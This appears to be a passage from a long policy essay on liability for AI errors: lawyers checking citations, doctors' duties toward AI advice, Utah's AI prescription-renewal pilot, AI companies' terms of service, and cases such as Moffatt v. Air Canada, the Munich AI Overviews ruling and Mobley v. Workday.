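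A harder case would be a junior lawyer whose firm requires an AI tool and whose supervising partner sets a deadline too short to check its output. The ABA's model rules excuse a junior lawyer for following a supervisor's instruction only if it reasonably settles an arguable question of duty, and whether to file unchecked citations is hardly arguable. The junior could refuse, but that might hurt their career, so most of the blame would belong to the partner.

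Courts also place duties on firms and their leaders. Rule 11 makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Sharp told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures to ensure that lawyers follow the rules on AI, and warned that courts would ask whether they had done so. She thought guidance alone had proved insufficient. Grimshaw found failures in the firm's management and referred its director to the regulator, even though the supervising solicitor had taken full responsibility. The two solicitors involved had certificates from an online course on generative AI, dated four days before the hearing.

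No court, bar or legal regulator appears to have put a similar duty on the companies that sell the tools, and those companies' contracts often leave checking to the customer. One likely reason is that courts and legal regulators can discipline lawyers but don't license software companies. The barrister O'Mahony has suggested an independent body to assess the abilities and risks of each AI tool that lawyers may use. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, has set up a working group to consider new rules on AI in court documents, as Ahmed and Akhter report in *Managing AI at the coalface*. Vendors could have a duty in addition to the lawyer's. For instance, a tool that linked every citation to an official copy of the case would make checking even easier.

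### When checking costs as much as the work

The argument that checking is easy is much weaker when an agent works through thousands of documents. Sharp notes that lawyers already use AI to help manage large disclosure exercises, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Suppose an agent reads 40,000 emails and marks 2,000 as relevant. At a minute each, a lawyer could check the marked emails in about 33 hours. But if the agent wrongly discards an email, the lawyer has no citation to look up that would reveal the mistake, and checking all 40,000 emails would take nearly 670 hours.

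Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a smaller set of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't necessarily have to read the whole set. The lawyer with the emails could similarly read a random sample of 300 from the 38,000 discarded ones. If none is relevant, the lawyer can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of the discarded emails are. That could still leave more than 300 relevant emails, any one of which might decide the case, so the lawyer can vouch for the method but not for every result. It would be fair to blame a lawyer who skipped the sample, but much less fair to blame one whose careful sample missed an email.

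The problem is worse if the agent also drafts the filing. It might write that nobody at the company raised a safety concern before March. No single search can confirm that claim, but the lawyer who signs the filing is as responsible for it as for a citation.

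## Can doctors answer for AI advice they cannot check?

Medical regulators treat doctors who use AI much as courts treat lawyers, even though a doctor often has nothing like a citation to look up. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors. Its *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) makes the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for "any harms that occur". Taken literally, this includes harms that no checking could have prevented. The FSMB wants doctors to be more accountable as a tool's work comes closer to practising medicine, because the risk to patients usually increases too. It focuses on doctors partly because state boards have no authority over the tools.

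The FSMB expects doctors to justify whatever they do with AI advice. A doctor who follows it without a reason of their own may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from it should record why and be ready to defend the decision. These expectations apply even to systems too complex for anyone to understand. The doctor should offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how such a system reached its output, but need not retrace its steps. Doctors can usually explain why a treatment suits a patient, but their explanation of how an opaque system arrived at its advice will often be a guess.

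Other regulators ask for less. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence (AI) in patient care* (2026) also leaves doctors responsible for all their clinical decisions, but they need to check AI output only "as far as is reasonably practicable". Doctors should use AI only where they are competent and can interpret its output for the individual patient. In *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies*, Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) also expects whoever created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. This is the weak form of the user-responsibility rule, but the GMC can't enforce it against developers because a different agency regulates medical devices.

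The Royal Australasian College of Physicians, a professional body for specialist doctors, warns in *Doctors left exposed as AI outpaces legal protections* (2026) that Australian physicians face "significant risks of sole legal liability" if AI tools cause harm. The college wants insurance and contracts to divide that risk fairly among developers, vendors, employers, hospitals and clinicians. "Sole" may overstate the danger, since the college's own position statement refers to "primary responsibility". A European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout* found radiologists divided. Of the respondents, 41 percent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

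In Britain, the responsible doctor often doesn't pay the claim. Medical Protection, which supports doctors in legal disputes, tells its members that they remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. But it expects state schemes to cover most claims against hospital doctors in the public system, and against family doctors in England and Wales.

### Why a risk score is harder to check than a citation

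Some medical AI is easy to check. A doctor who uses AI to write up a consultation was in the room and can correct the note from memory, so it is reasonable for the FSMB to require that review.

Suppose a system reads a lung scan and gives a spot a 72 percent risk of being cancer. The radiologist can check that the scan belongs to the right patient, that a regulator approved the system for this purpose, and that the developer tested it on similar patients. The radiologist can also compare the score with the patient's history and lab results. None of this shows whether 72 percent is right. A biopsy could show whether the spot is cancer, but the score is meant to help decide who needs one. The radiologist could also reread the scan, but the hospital bought the system to improve on that judgement.

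Even a biopsy wouldn't confirm the score, because some spots with a 72 percent risk are harmless. Someone would have to follow several hundred patients with similar scores and see whether about 72 percent of them had cancer. A hospital or developer can do that, but a doctor with one patient can't.

Having a doctor repeat the judgement also helps less as AI improves. Suppose a radiologist classifies 80 of 100 scans correctly, the AI classifies 90 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 26 scans, and the AI will be right on 18 of those and the radiologist on 8. If the radiologist always overruled the AI, about 80 scans would be classified correctly. Always deferring to it would give 90, the same as using the AI alone. To do better than that, the radiologist would have to overrule the AI correctly more often than wrongly, without knowing which scans it had misclassified.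 On about two other scans both would be wrong, and because they agreed, comparing their answers would not reveal the mistake.

Doctors can still make diagnoses more accurate, which is a good reason to keep them involved. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of realistic written cases. Combinations of AI systems were more accurate than 85 percent of doctors, but groups that combined people and AI did better than either alone, because people and AI made different mistakes. However, spotting the one score that is wrong is harder than pooling many diagnoses, particularly since people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias).

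A fair duty to check would therefore mostly concern the tool and how the doctor uses it. The Irish Times' *AI use by doctors brings ‘significant’ challenges, says Medical Council* (2025) reports that Ireland's Medical Council tells doctors to "have confidence in the standard of the tool", which is close to such a duty. A doctor should know what the tool is for, notice when a patient falls outside that purpose, and investigate when the score conflicts with other evidence. A doctor who sends a patient home with an obvious tumour because the score was low deserves blame, but one who takes all these precautions and follows a wrong score doesn't.

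### Liability for following and for ignoring AI

Doctors may face legal claims for following wrong AI advice or for ignoring correct advice. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* (Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026) raises both possibilities for surgeons. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that the two risks aren't equal.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, a radiologist missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in what they revealed about AI.

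In the brain case, just over 56 percent of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, and 50 percent did when the AI had missed the bleeding too. That difference could be chance, since each version had at most about 260 readers. When the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had not, nearly 75 percent sided with the patient. So the AI hurt the radiologist's case with these jurors only when it was right and the radiologist disagreed with it. When the AI had also missed the bleeding and participants learned how often its all-clear results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from 50 percent to a third.

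The experiment covered only missed findings. It didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who believed an AI's false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a risky procedure.

Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge a missed diagnosis. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with 282 participants, in which the AI flagged bleeding that the radiologist wrongly ruled out. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's flag already visible, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist read it once before seeing the flag and again afterwards. The error and the injury were the same in both versions, so participants were probably giving credit for an independent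 judgement. But reading every scan twice takes time, and a hospital that sets the pace of work may not allow it.

Jurors are also likely to see an unrepresentative sample of the cases in which doctors disagree with AI. Berz gives the example of an ordinary screening test for breast cancer, which 1 percent of the women tested have. The test catches 90 percent of cancers and wrongly flags 9 percent of healthy women. If an AI with those error rates read 10,000 mammograms, it would flag 981 women, of whom only 90 had cancer. A radiologist who overruled a flag would often be right, but the 891 healthy women would have no reason to sue over a missed cancer. A jury would see only cases brought by women among the 90 who had cancer, and might conclude that the radiologist had ignored an obvious warning. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers on both radiology studies, warns that the fear of wrongly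 disagreeing with AI leads to extra scans and tests, which patients have to go through and everyone pays for.

Responsibility is harder to judge when AI gives advice about treatment, because a doctor can also appeal to usual practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested this with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views mattered because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while American courts often use juries. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy had harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

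When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors who accepted the advice an average score of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended the nonstandard dose, the scores were about the same, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. Both German groups also preferred doctors who accepted standard advice and made no clear distinction when the advice was nonstandard. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults.

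A doctor who rejected the standard dose had departed from usual practice as well as from the AI's advice, so part of the low rating may have nothing to do with AI. Comparing doctors who gave the same nonstandard dose is a better test of the AI's influence. Americans rated these doctors 5.16 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if it had advised the standard one. German doctors showed a similar preference, but the German public hardly distinguished between the two. Some legal scholars had predicted that fear of liability would discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice. These results suggest that AI support can protect a doctor, at least when American jurors or German doctors are judging.

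All these participants judged short written stories, without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements partly on what they expect jurors to think. If doctors learn that agreeing with AI is safer for them, holding them responsible could weaken the independent judgement that regulators want.

### When the AI is better than the average doctor

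Berz asks what English negligence law should require as AI overtakes doctors at some tasks. One of her examples is a Microsoft system that reached up to 85 percent accuracy on a set of case studies. Experienced doctors' accuracy on them was less than a quarter of that. To decide whether a doctor was negligent, English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, and whether that opinion has a logical basis, so a wrong decision isn't always negligent.

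Berz argues that better average accuracy alone doesn't oblige a doctor to use AI or follow its advice. An AI that beats the average doctor may not beat this particular doctor, and may be worse for this particular patient if its training data included few similar people. Stress tests of some hospital models found that they missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. A duty to follow AI should arise, in Berz's view, only when several conditions hold:

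- A regulator has approved the tool, and the doctor is using it for its approved purpose on a suitable patient.
- A body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments and technology for England's health service, has endorsed it.
- The doctor has information about the tool's data and limits beforehand, and can understand in clinical terms why it gave a particular output.

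A display might meet the last condition by showing which features of a tumour raised the score and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. Once all the conditions hold, a doctor who departs from the advice needs a clinical reason, not just unease. Following an endorsed tool would usually count as reasonable care. It might not if the doctor used the tool outside its purpose, ignored evidence against its output, or followed an output with no discernible reason when the stakes were grave. Berz concludes that English doctors currently have no general duty to follow AI advice.

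This approach moves much of the work of judging AI from the doctor to institutions that can test it on many patients. It also gives hospitals a reason to keep good records. In an English case about workplace noise, an employer had failed to take the required measurements, so the court treated the worker's evidence more favourably. Berz thinks courts could reason similarly about a hospital that failed to record what its AI recommended and how the doctor responded. A hospital also shouldn't gain an advantage in court by choosing a system nobody can explain.

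The demand for understandable output is the most debatable part of Berz's account. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing the details of the trials because they trust that the drugs met clear standards of safety and effectiveness. Berz replies that approval of an AI tool gives no comparable assurance, and that good average results can hide harm to minorities or people with rare conditions. These are strong reasons for better testing, including separate tests on such patients, but weaker reasons for requiring an on-screen explanation, which Berz admits can overwhelm doctors instead of helping them. If a tool had passed such tests, a doctor who rejected its advice only because it came without an explanation would be hard to defend.

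### Who answers as the AI does more?

The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest association of doctors, says developers of autonomous clinical AI should accept liability for it and insure against it. In June 2026, AMA delegates also asked for doctors to have more control. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will press for laws requiring such tools to work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician".

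These two positions can conflict, because a developer facing a claim could argue that the doctor who directed the tool should pay. They are compatible if directing the tool means deciding which patients it suits and what it may do, while the developer answers for errors within those limits. Doctors would gain from both, since they would keep their authority and lose some liability.

Iong (2026), in *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, proposes moving liability in stages. The doctor would remain mainly responsible for decisions made with assistive AI. As systems act with less human involvement, more liability would pass to developers and hospitals, backed by insurance and by monitoring after release. Iong acknowledges that a developer may deny responsibility for what a system learned after its sale, and that a hospital bearing all the liability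 may avoid useful AI. Iong opposes making the AI itself liable, partly because its makers and users could then escape responsibility.

In *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China*, Zhang (2026) proposes sorting medical AI into four levels, based on how much the AI decides and how much it affects the relationship between doctor and patient. The level would determine who may make a decision, what doctors must tell patients about the AI, and who is liable. Zhang links disclosure to liability because doctors who are unsure of their own liability may protect themselves by overwhelming patients with warnings.

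Staged schemes reduce the doctor's accountability as AI takes over more of the work, whereas the FSMB increases it. The FSMB's approach makes sense while the doctor still decides what happens to the patient, because a more powerful tool calls for more care in choosing and using it. Once the tool acts without waiting for the doctor, the doctor can answer for the decision to use it but has little influence over each result. The stages may be hard to tell apart in practice, because a system that officially only advises may in effect decide if the radiologist has twenty seconds to disagree.

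### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is testing this transfer of work from doctors to AI. In the pilot, an AI system from the health technology company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs that treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State and federal law normally prohibit AI from prescribing. According to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah lifted that ban for the pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration indicated that it would not step in.

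The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the AI process 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of drugs that a licensed professional has already prescribed. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. In the first of the pilot's three phases, a licensed clinician must authorise every request before it goes to the pharmacy. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says this review covers the first 250 patients. If the system proves safe enough, the state plans to reduce human oversight gradually.

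In spring 2026, after about three months, the pilot was still in Phase 1, although news reports have described the AI as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the cases where its system and the clinicians disagreed as minor to moderate risk at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

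A clinician who authorises each renewal controls it, but may lack the information to judge it. In a policy memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) compared the pharmacy dispensing records available for renewals with a patient's full medical record. Dispensing records don't reliably show recent kidney tests, a new diagnosis or a pregnancy, any of which could make a renewal dangerous. The office admitted that these gaps matter most in the long-term treatment that Doctronic handles.

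The office nevertheless decided against making full records compulsory. It noted that busy clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without a doctor's authorisation. Requiring full records would also exclude some patients who have no regular doctor. The list of eligible drugs already leaves out those that need routine laboratory monitoring. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video or phone appointment, and note the reason if they decline. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list and adding safeguards for blood thinners, steroids and a diuretic. These measures give the company and the state some of the work of preventing errors, rather than leaving it all to the clinician who approves the renewal.

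Doctronic's terms of service declared that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In the same memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals, because Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgement. Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) reports that Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for AI. Malpractice insurance normally pays only when the insured party is liable, so the policy would be worth little to an injured patient if a court upheld the disclaimer. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts hadn't yet decided whether the company behind such an AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

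By July, Utah's medical board wanted the state's AI prescription pilot halted, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026). The state continued to allow similar projects. In October, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reported early state data in which reviewing physicians agreed with Doctronic's system in 91 percent of cases at first and 97 percent after a second review. Yesil described the reduction in human oversight as still planned. Other companies in the same state programme are moving into refills for chronic diseases and first prescriptions for acne.

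At 97 percent agreement, physicians would have decided about 300 of every 10,000 renewals differently. The AI may have been more cautious than the physician in some of those cases, so they can't all be counted as injuries. Yesil points out that agreement doesn't prove a renewal was safe either, because a physician and an AI can follow the same protocol and miss the same problem.

If Utah removes the clinician from individual renewals, the patient will be the only user left. Patients can fairly be expected to report their symptoms and other medicines honestly, but they rely on the AI to judge whether a drug is still safe because that takes medical training. The strong form of the user-responsibility rule would make them answer for the AI's mistakes.

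## Can companies pass responsibility to users by contract or policy?

Many AI companies besides Doctronic limit their liability by contract. Developers pass responsibility to users in their terms of service, employers do so in staff policies, and businesses tell customers in posted notices to check their chatbots' answers. Such arrangements can determine which party to an agreement bears a loss, but they can't remove the claim of an injured person who never agreed to them.

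### What developers' terms ask of users

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and they use it at their "sole risk". They also may not use output about a person for decisions that seriously affect that person, such as decisions about credit, jobs or housing. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) advise users not to rely on anything its model Claude produces without independently confirming it. Google has given business customers similar warnings about its AI features, according to Synthedia's *Google Adds Broad Generative AI Indemnity*. Microsoft went furthest in October 2025, when its terms for the consumer version of Copilot described it as being for "entertainment purposes only".

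These warnings don't match what the products do. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reports that some lawyers mistook a change in OpenAI's policies for a ban on legal advice. ChatGPT would still draft a contract for anyone who asked.

OpenAI and Anthropic also make users responsible for what agents do. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of "dots" and other agentic features decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and are responsible for its actions, including purchases. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, dates these duties to 30 September 2026. Anthropic makes users responsible for all actions Claude takes based on their inputs, and warns that those actions may not "operate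 as you intended".

OpenAI's standard for oversight is sensible, because users can usually set limits and can check an agent more closely when more is at stake. But users remain responsible for the agent's actions even if they oversaw it well. Anthropic's advice to confirm results independently suits written answers better than actions, because it's too late to correct an email once the agent has sent it.

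The terms also limit what each company will pay, and some include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's costs if an outsider sues.

| Terms | Usual limit on what the developer pays | Main indemnities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer | $100 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater | Businesses on these terms cover OpenAI; individuals don't |
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | The user covers Anthropic for claims related to their use |
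| OpenAI, business | 12 months' fees | OpenAI covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its content, its applications or misuse |
| Anthropic, business | 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers intellectual property claims; the customer covers claims about its data or prohibited uses |

The business rows come from OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (May 2025) and Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI's current agreement, dated January 2026, keeps the 12-month limit, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. For someone paying $20 a month for a year, the consumer limits are $240 at OpenAI and $120 at Anthropic. Google's *Terms of Service* (2024) set the consumer limit at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever is greater. Microsoft's general consumer agreement has long set the limit at one month's fees, or $10 for a free service.

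Anthropic asks for a broader indemnity from individuals than from companies. Companies agree to cover Anthropic against claims that concern their own data or a use that Anthropic prohibits, while individuals agree to cover it against any claim related to their use of Claude, even if they followed every rule.

Business customers also get protection that consumers don't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise to defend them if someone alleges that AI output infringes copyright or other intellectual property, and Microsoft has made a similar promise since 2023. Google Cloud covers claims about its training data as well as output, but only for paid use, according to Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. None of these promises covers a wrong dose, a false accusation or an agent's mistaken purchase. Google's terms of 12 October 2026 extend customers' duty to indemnify Google to breaches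 of its rules that involve AI agents, according to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*.

### The developers' reasons

A company that sells a general-purpose model can't see what each customer does with an answer. The same paragraph about blood pressure could go into a novel, a school essay or a patient's treatment plan, and often only the user knows which. Closer monitoring would also intrude on customers. Anthropic promises businesses not to train models on their content, and OpenAI promises to use it only for limited purposes, such as providing the service and preventing abuse. Unlimited liability would probably raise prices for everyone or lead developers to withdraw risky features, because a $20 subscription can't pay for many lost contracts.

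Businesses can also bargain. OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum* raises the limit to $1 million or three times a year's payments, whichever is greater, but only for claims under the addendum, which concerns patient data. Bargaining seems to have less effect on who checks the output. In an agreement for US government buyers, OpenAI accepted tighter restrictions on how it may use their data, but the customer is still "solely responsible" for all use of the output and for evaluating its accuracy. Large customers may have won more in unpublished contracts, but consumers can't negotiate that clause away, and a dental practice has little chance of doing so.

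Developers already cover copyright claims against their customers without seeing each use, which weakens the argument that they can't take responsibility for uses they don't see. They manage the risk by setting conditions. OpenAI, for example, withdraws its protection from customers who switch off its filters or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Developers could make a similar promise about an agent that ignores clear written limits. They probably cover copyright because they chose the training data and because companies were reluctant to buy without that protection.

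### What a contract can't do

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose an online shop pays a developer for an AI agent that answers customers. The agent falsely tells customers that a rival sells stolen goods, and the rival loses $50,000 in sales. The rival never accepted the developer's terms, so those terms can't stop it from suing the shop, the developer or both, though whether it wins depends on defamation law.

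The contract affects how the shop and the developer divide the loss afterwards. If a court orders the shop to pay the full $50,000 and the contract limits the developer's liability to 12 months' fees, the shop can recover at most $2,400 from the developer and must bear the other $47,600. If the court orders the developer to pay and the shop has promised an indemnity, the developer can demand the money from the shop. But the rival doesn't have to wait for that dispute to end, and if the shop is bankrupt, the developer bears the loss.

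Contract terms have limits even between the company and the user who accepted them. OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their limits on liability apply only as far as the law permits. In Britain, a business can't use a contract to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. OpenAI has separate terms for consumers in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

### When an employer makes staff responsible

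Workplace policies have a similar limit. In its 2023 interim guidelines, for example, the city of Boston told staff to check all AI-generated content and reminded them that technology doesn't excuse them from accountability. Such a rule governs the relationship between employer and employee. If a bank clerk gives a customer false information from an AI system, vicarious liability usually lets the customer claim against the bank, whatever the clerk has signed.

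Clients also hold the firm they hired responsible. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. Deloitte had used generative AI to prepare the report. The government could get the refund without finding out which consultant had typed the prompt.

Employers often can't recover such losses from staff. California requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs, and German courts don't make employees pay for slight negligence. Employers therefore enforce a workplace policy mainly through discipline, from a warning to dismissal, and that discipline is fair only if the employee meets the conditions for blame.

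When those conditions hold, the policy is useful. The employee who asked for a sales forecast often knows best whether the figures look wrong, and shouldn't be able to pass on a bad forecast and blame the AI. But an employer can see patterns that one employee can't. If forty people make the same kind of error with the same program, disciplining each of them doesn't fix the program, which the employer chose and could replace.

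### Can a company tell customers to check its chatbot?

Customers are further removed from the decision to use AI than employees are. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied afterwards and was refused.

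In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Air Canada also argued that the correct information was on another page of its website. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care and ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

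Rivers in effect applied the instrumental view to the deployer. The chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, so Air Canada was responsible for it. Moffatt could have checked the chatbot's answer with one click, which is less work than courts expect of a lawyer checking a citation. But a lawyer assures the court that the citations have been checked, while a customer asks an airline about its fares because the airline should know them. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it didn't depend on whether Air Canada had warned users to verify the chatbot's answers. A clear warning might have made Moffatt's reliance on them less reasonable.

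New York City's MyCity chatbot carried warnings. The city launched it in 2023, using Microsoft's technology, to help business owners follow local rules. In March 2024, the news site The Markup found that it gave illegal advice, such as telling shops they could refuse cash. The city kept it online as a pilot and strengthened its warning that the answers weren't legal advice. In January 2026, Mayor Mamdani said he would shut it down.

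No court appears to have ruled on the harm the chatbot might have caused. Still, the arrangement barely made sense, because the city could fine a shopkeeper for following the city's own advice. The shopkeeper could have looked up the law, but the chatbot was meant to save small businesses that work. Checking every answer would have removed most of that benefit, and the warning shifted the risk of trusting the answers to people who knew less about the law than the city did.

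Developers help create these notices. Anthropic requires its business customers to tell their users not to rely on factual claims in Claude's output without checking them. A business could meet that requirement with one line under the chat window, but the line might not protect the business in court.

### The Munich ruling on Google

A German court has ruled on a case in which the people harmed weren't users. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above many search results, wrongly linked two Munich publishers to scams. According to UTS (2026), the false claims appeared when someone searched for the publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam". *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that the court found the system had confused the publishers with disreputable companies. The publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter,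 but Google didn't correct the summaries, according to *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (Tech Newsday, 2026).

On 28 May 2026, Munich Regional Court I issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat false claims made in its AI Overviews, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. In Germany, a search engine that just lists links normally becomes liable for the content of other people's pages only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court instead treated the summaries as Google's own content and held it directly liable. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the false statement ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

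A German court rejected Google's argument that users were responsible for checking the results, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court also found that a disclaimer asking users to verify the summaries was not enough, ASIS International reports. That seems right, because a verification notice can protect only the person who reads it. Someone who reads a summary falsely saying that a publisher runs scams may buy elsewhere, and the publisher can't make them check.

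Google says its summaries are designed to reflect information already on the web. In June it announced an appeal and stressed that the ruling wasn't final. The injunction also doesn't settle whether Google would have to pay damages. German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding it at fault, but damages for defamation usually require fault.

### Should the vendor answer beside the employer?

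Job applicants are usually outsiders to these contracts too, because employers choose the software that screens them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. His case could make Workday liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use its software.

In 2024, a federal court in California decided that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday might be the employers' "agent", according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Here "agent" has its legal meaning, someone who acts on another's behalf, and refers to Workday rather than its software. Chang's *Algorithm as Agent* (2026) cites three federal discrimination laws that count an employer's agents as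 employers. The court found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which it distinguished from providing software that merely applies an employer's own criteria.

In May 2025 the court let the age claims go forward for a group of applicants. Workday had objected that its tools' effects could differ between employers, but the court found a common policy in the alleged use of Workday's recommendation system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" (Law and the Workplace, *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage*, 2025). This complicates the argument that developers can't see each use. A vendor may not know why one employer rejected one candidate, but it is often better placed than any single employer to test whether its software disadvantages older applicants.

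Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over neutral-looking practices that disadvantage older people. In 2026, the court refused to dismiss the claims, according to HR Dive. Mobley filed a new version of his complaint that March, and the case was still pending in late April, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. If Mobley wins, Workday would be liable along with the employers. Contracts between Workday and the employers could divide the cost, but they couldn't take away an applicant's claim.

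### From tool to insider

Some corporate advice now compares AI to an employee instead of a tool. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

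If an agent is treated like an employee, much of the work of supervising it falls to the company rather than to individual users. When an employee has access to the bank accounts, companies restrict which systems that person can reach, require a second signature for large payments, keep records and can cut off access at once. They don't normally ask one colleague to keep watch. Someone in accounts who asks an agent to match invoices usually can't stop it from opening the payroll files, but the IT department can.

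The comparison also has limits. A company can't dismiss or sue a model as it could a dishonest employee. Nadella addresses his advice to companies that deploy AI, but Microsoft also sells it. An employer can interview an accountant and call her references, but a company that rents a model depends on the vendor to explain how the model behaves, and the vendor may replace it with a new version. To manage a model as an insider, the company would need the vendor to disclose test results and known faults, and to give notice before changing the model.

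## How well can people catch an AI's mistakes?

Whether a company treats its AI as a tool or as an insider, somebody has to notice when it is wrong. The user-responsibility rule assumes that a careful user can. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists doubted that people could do this with automated machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about the operators who monitor automated industrial plants.

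Operators who rarely run a plant by hand get worse at it, yet they have to take over when the automation can't handle a problem. By then the plant is usually behaving oddly, so running it takes more skill than normal. People also can't stay alert for long while watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Companies often automate a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether the machine is doing it well. Bainbridge thought the most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

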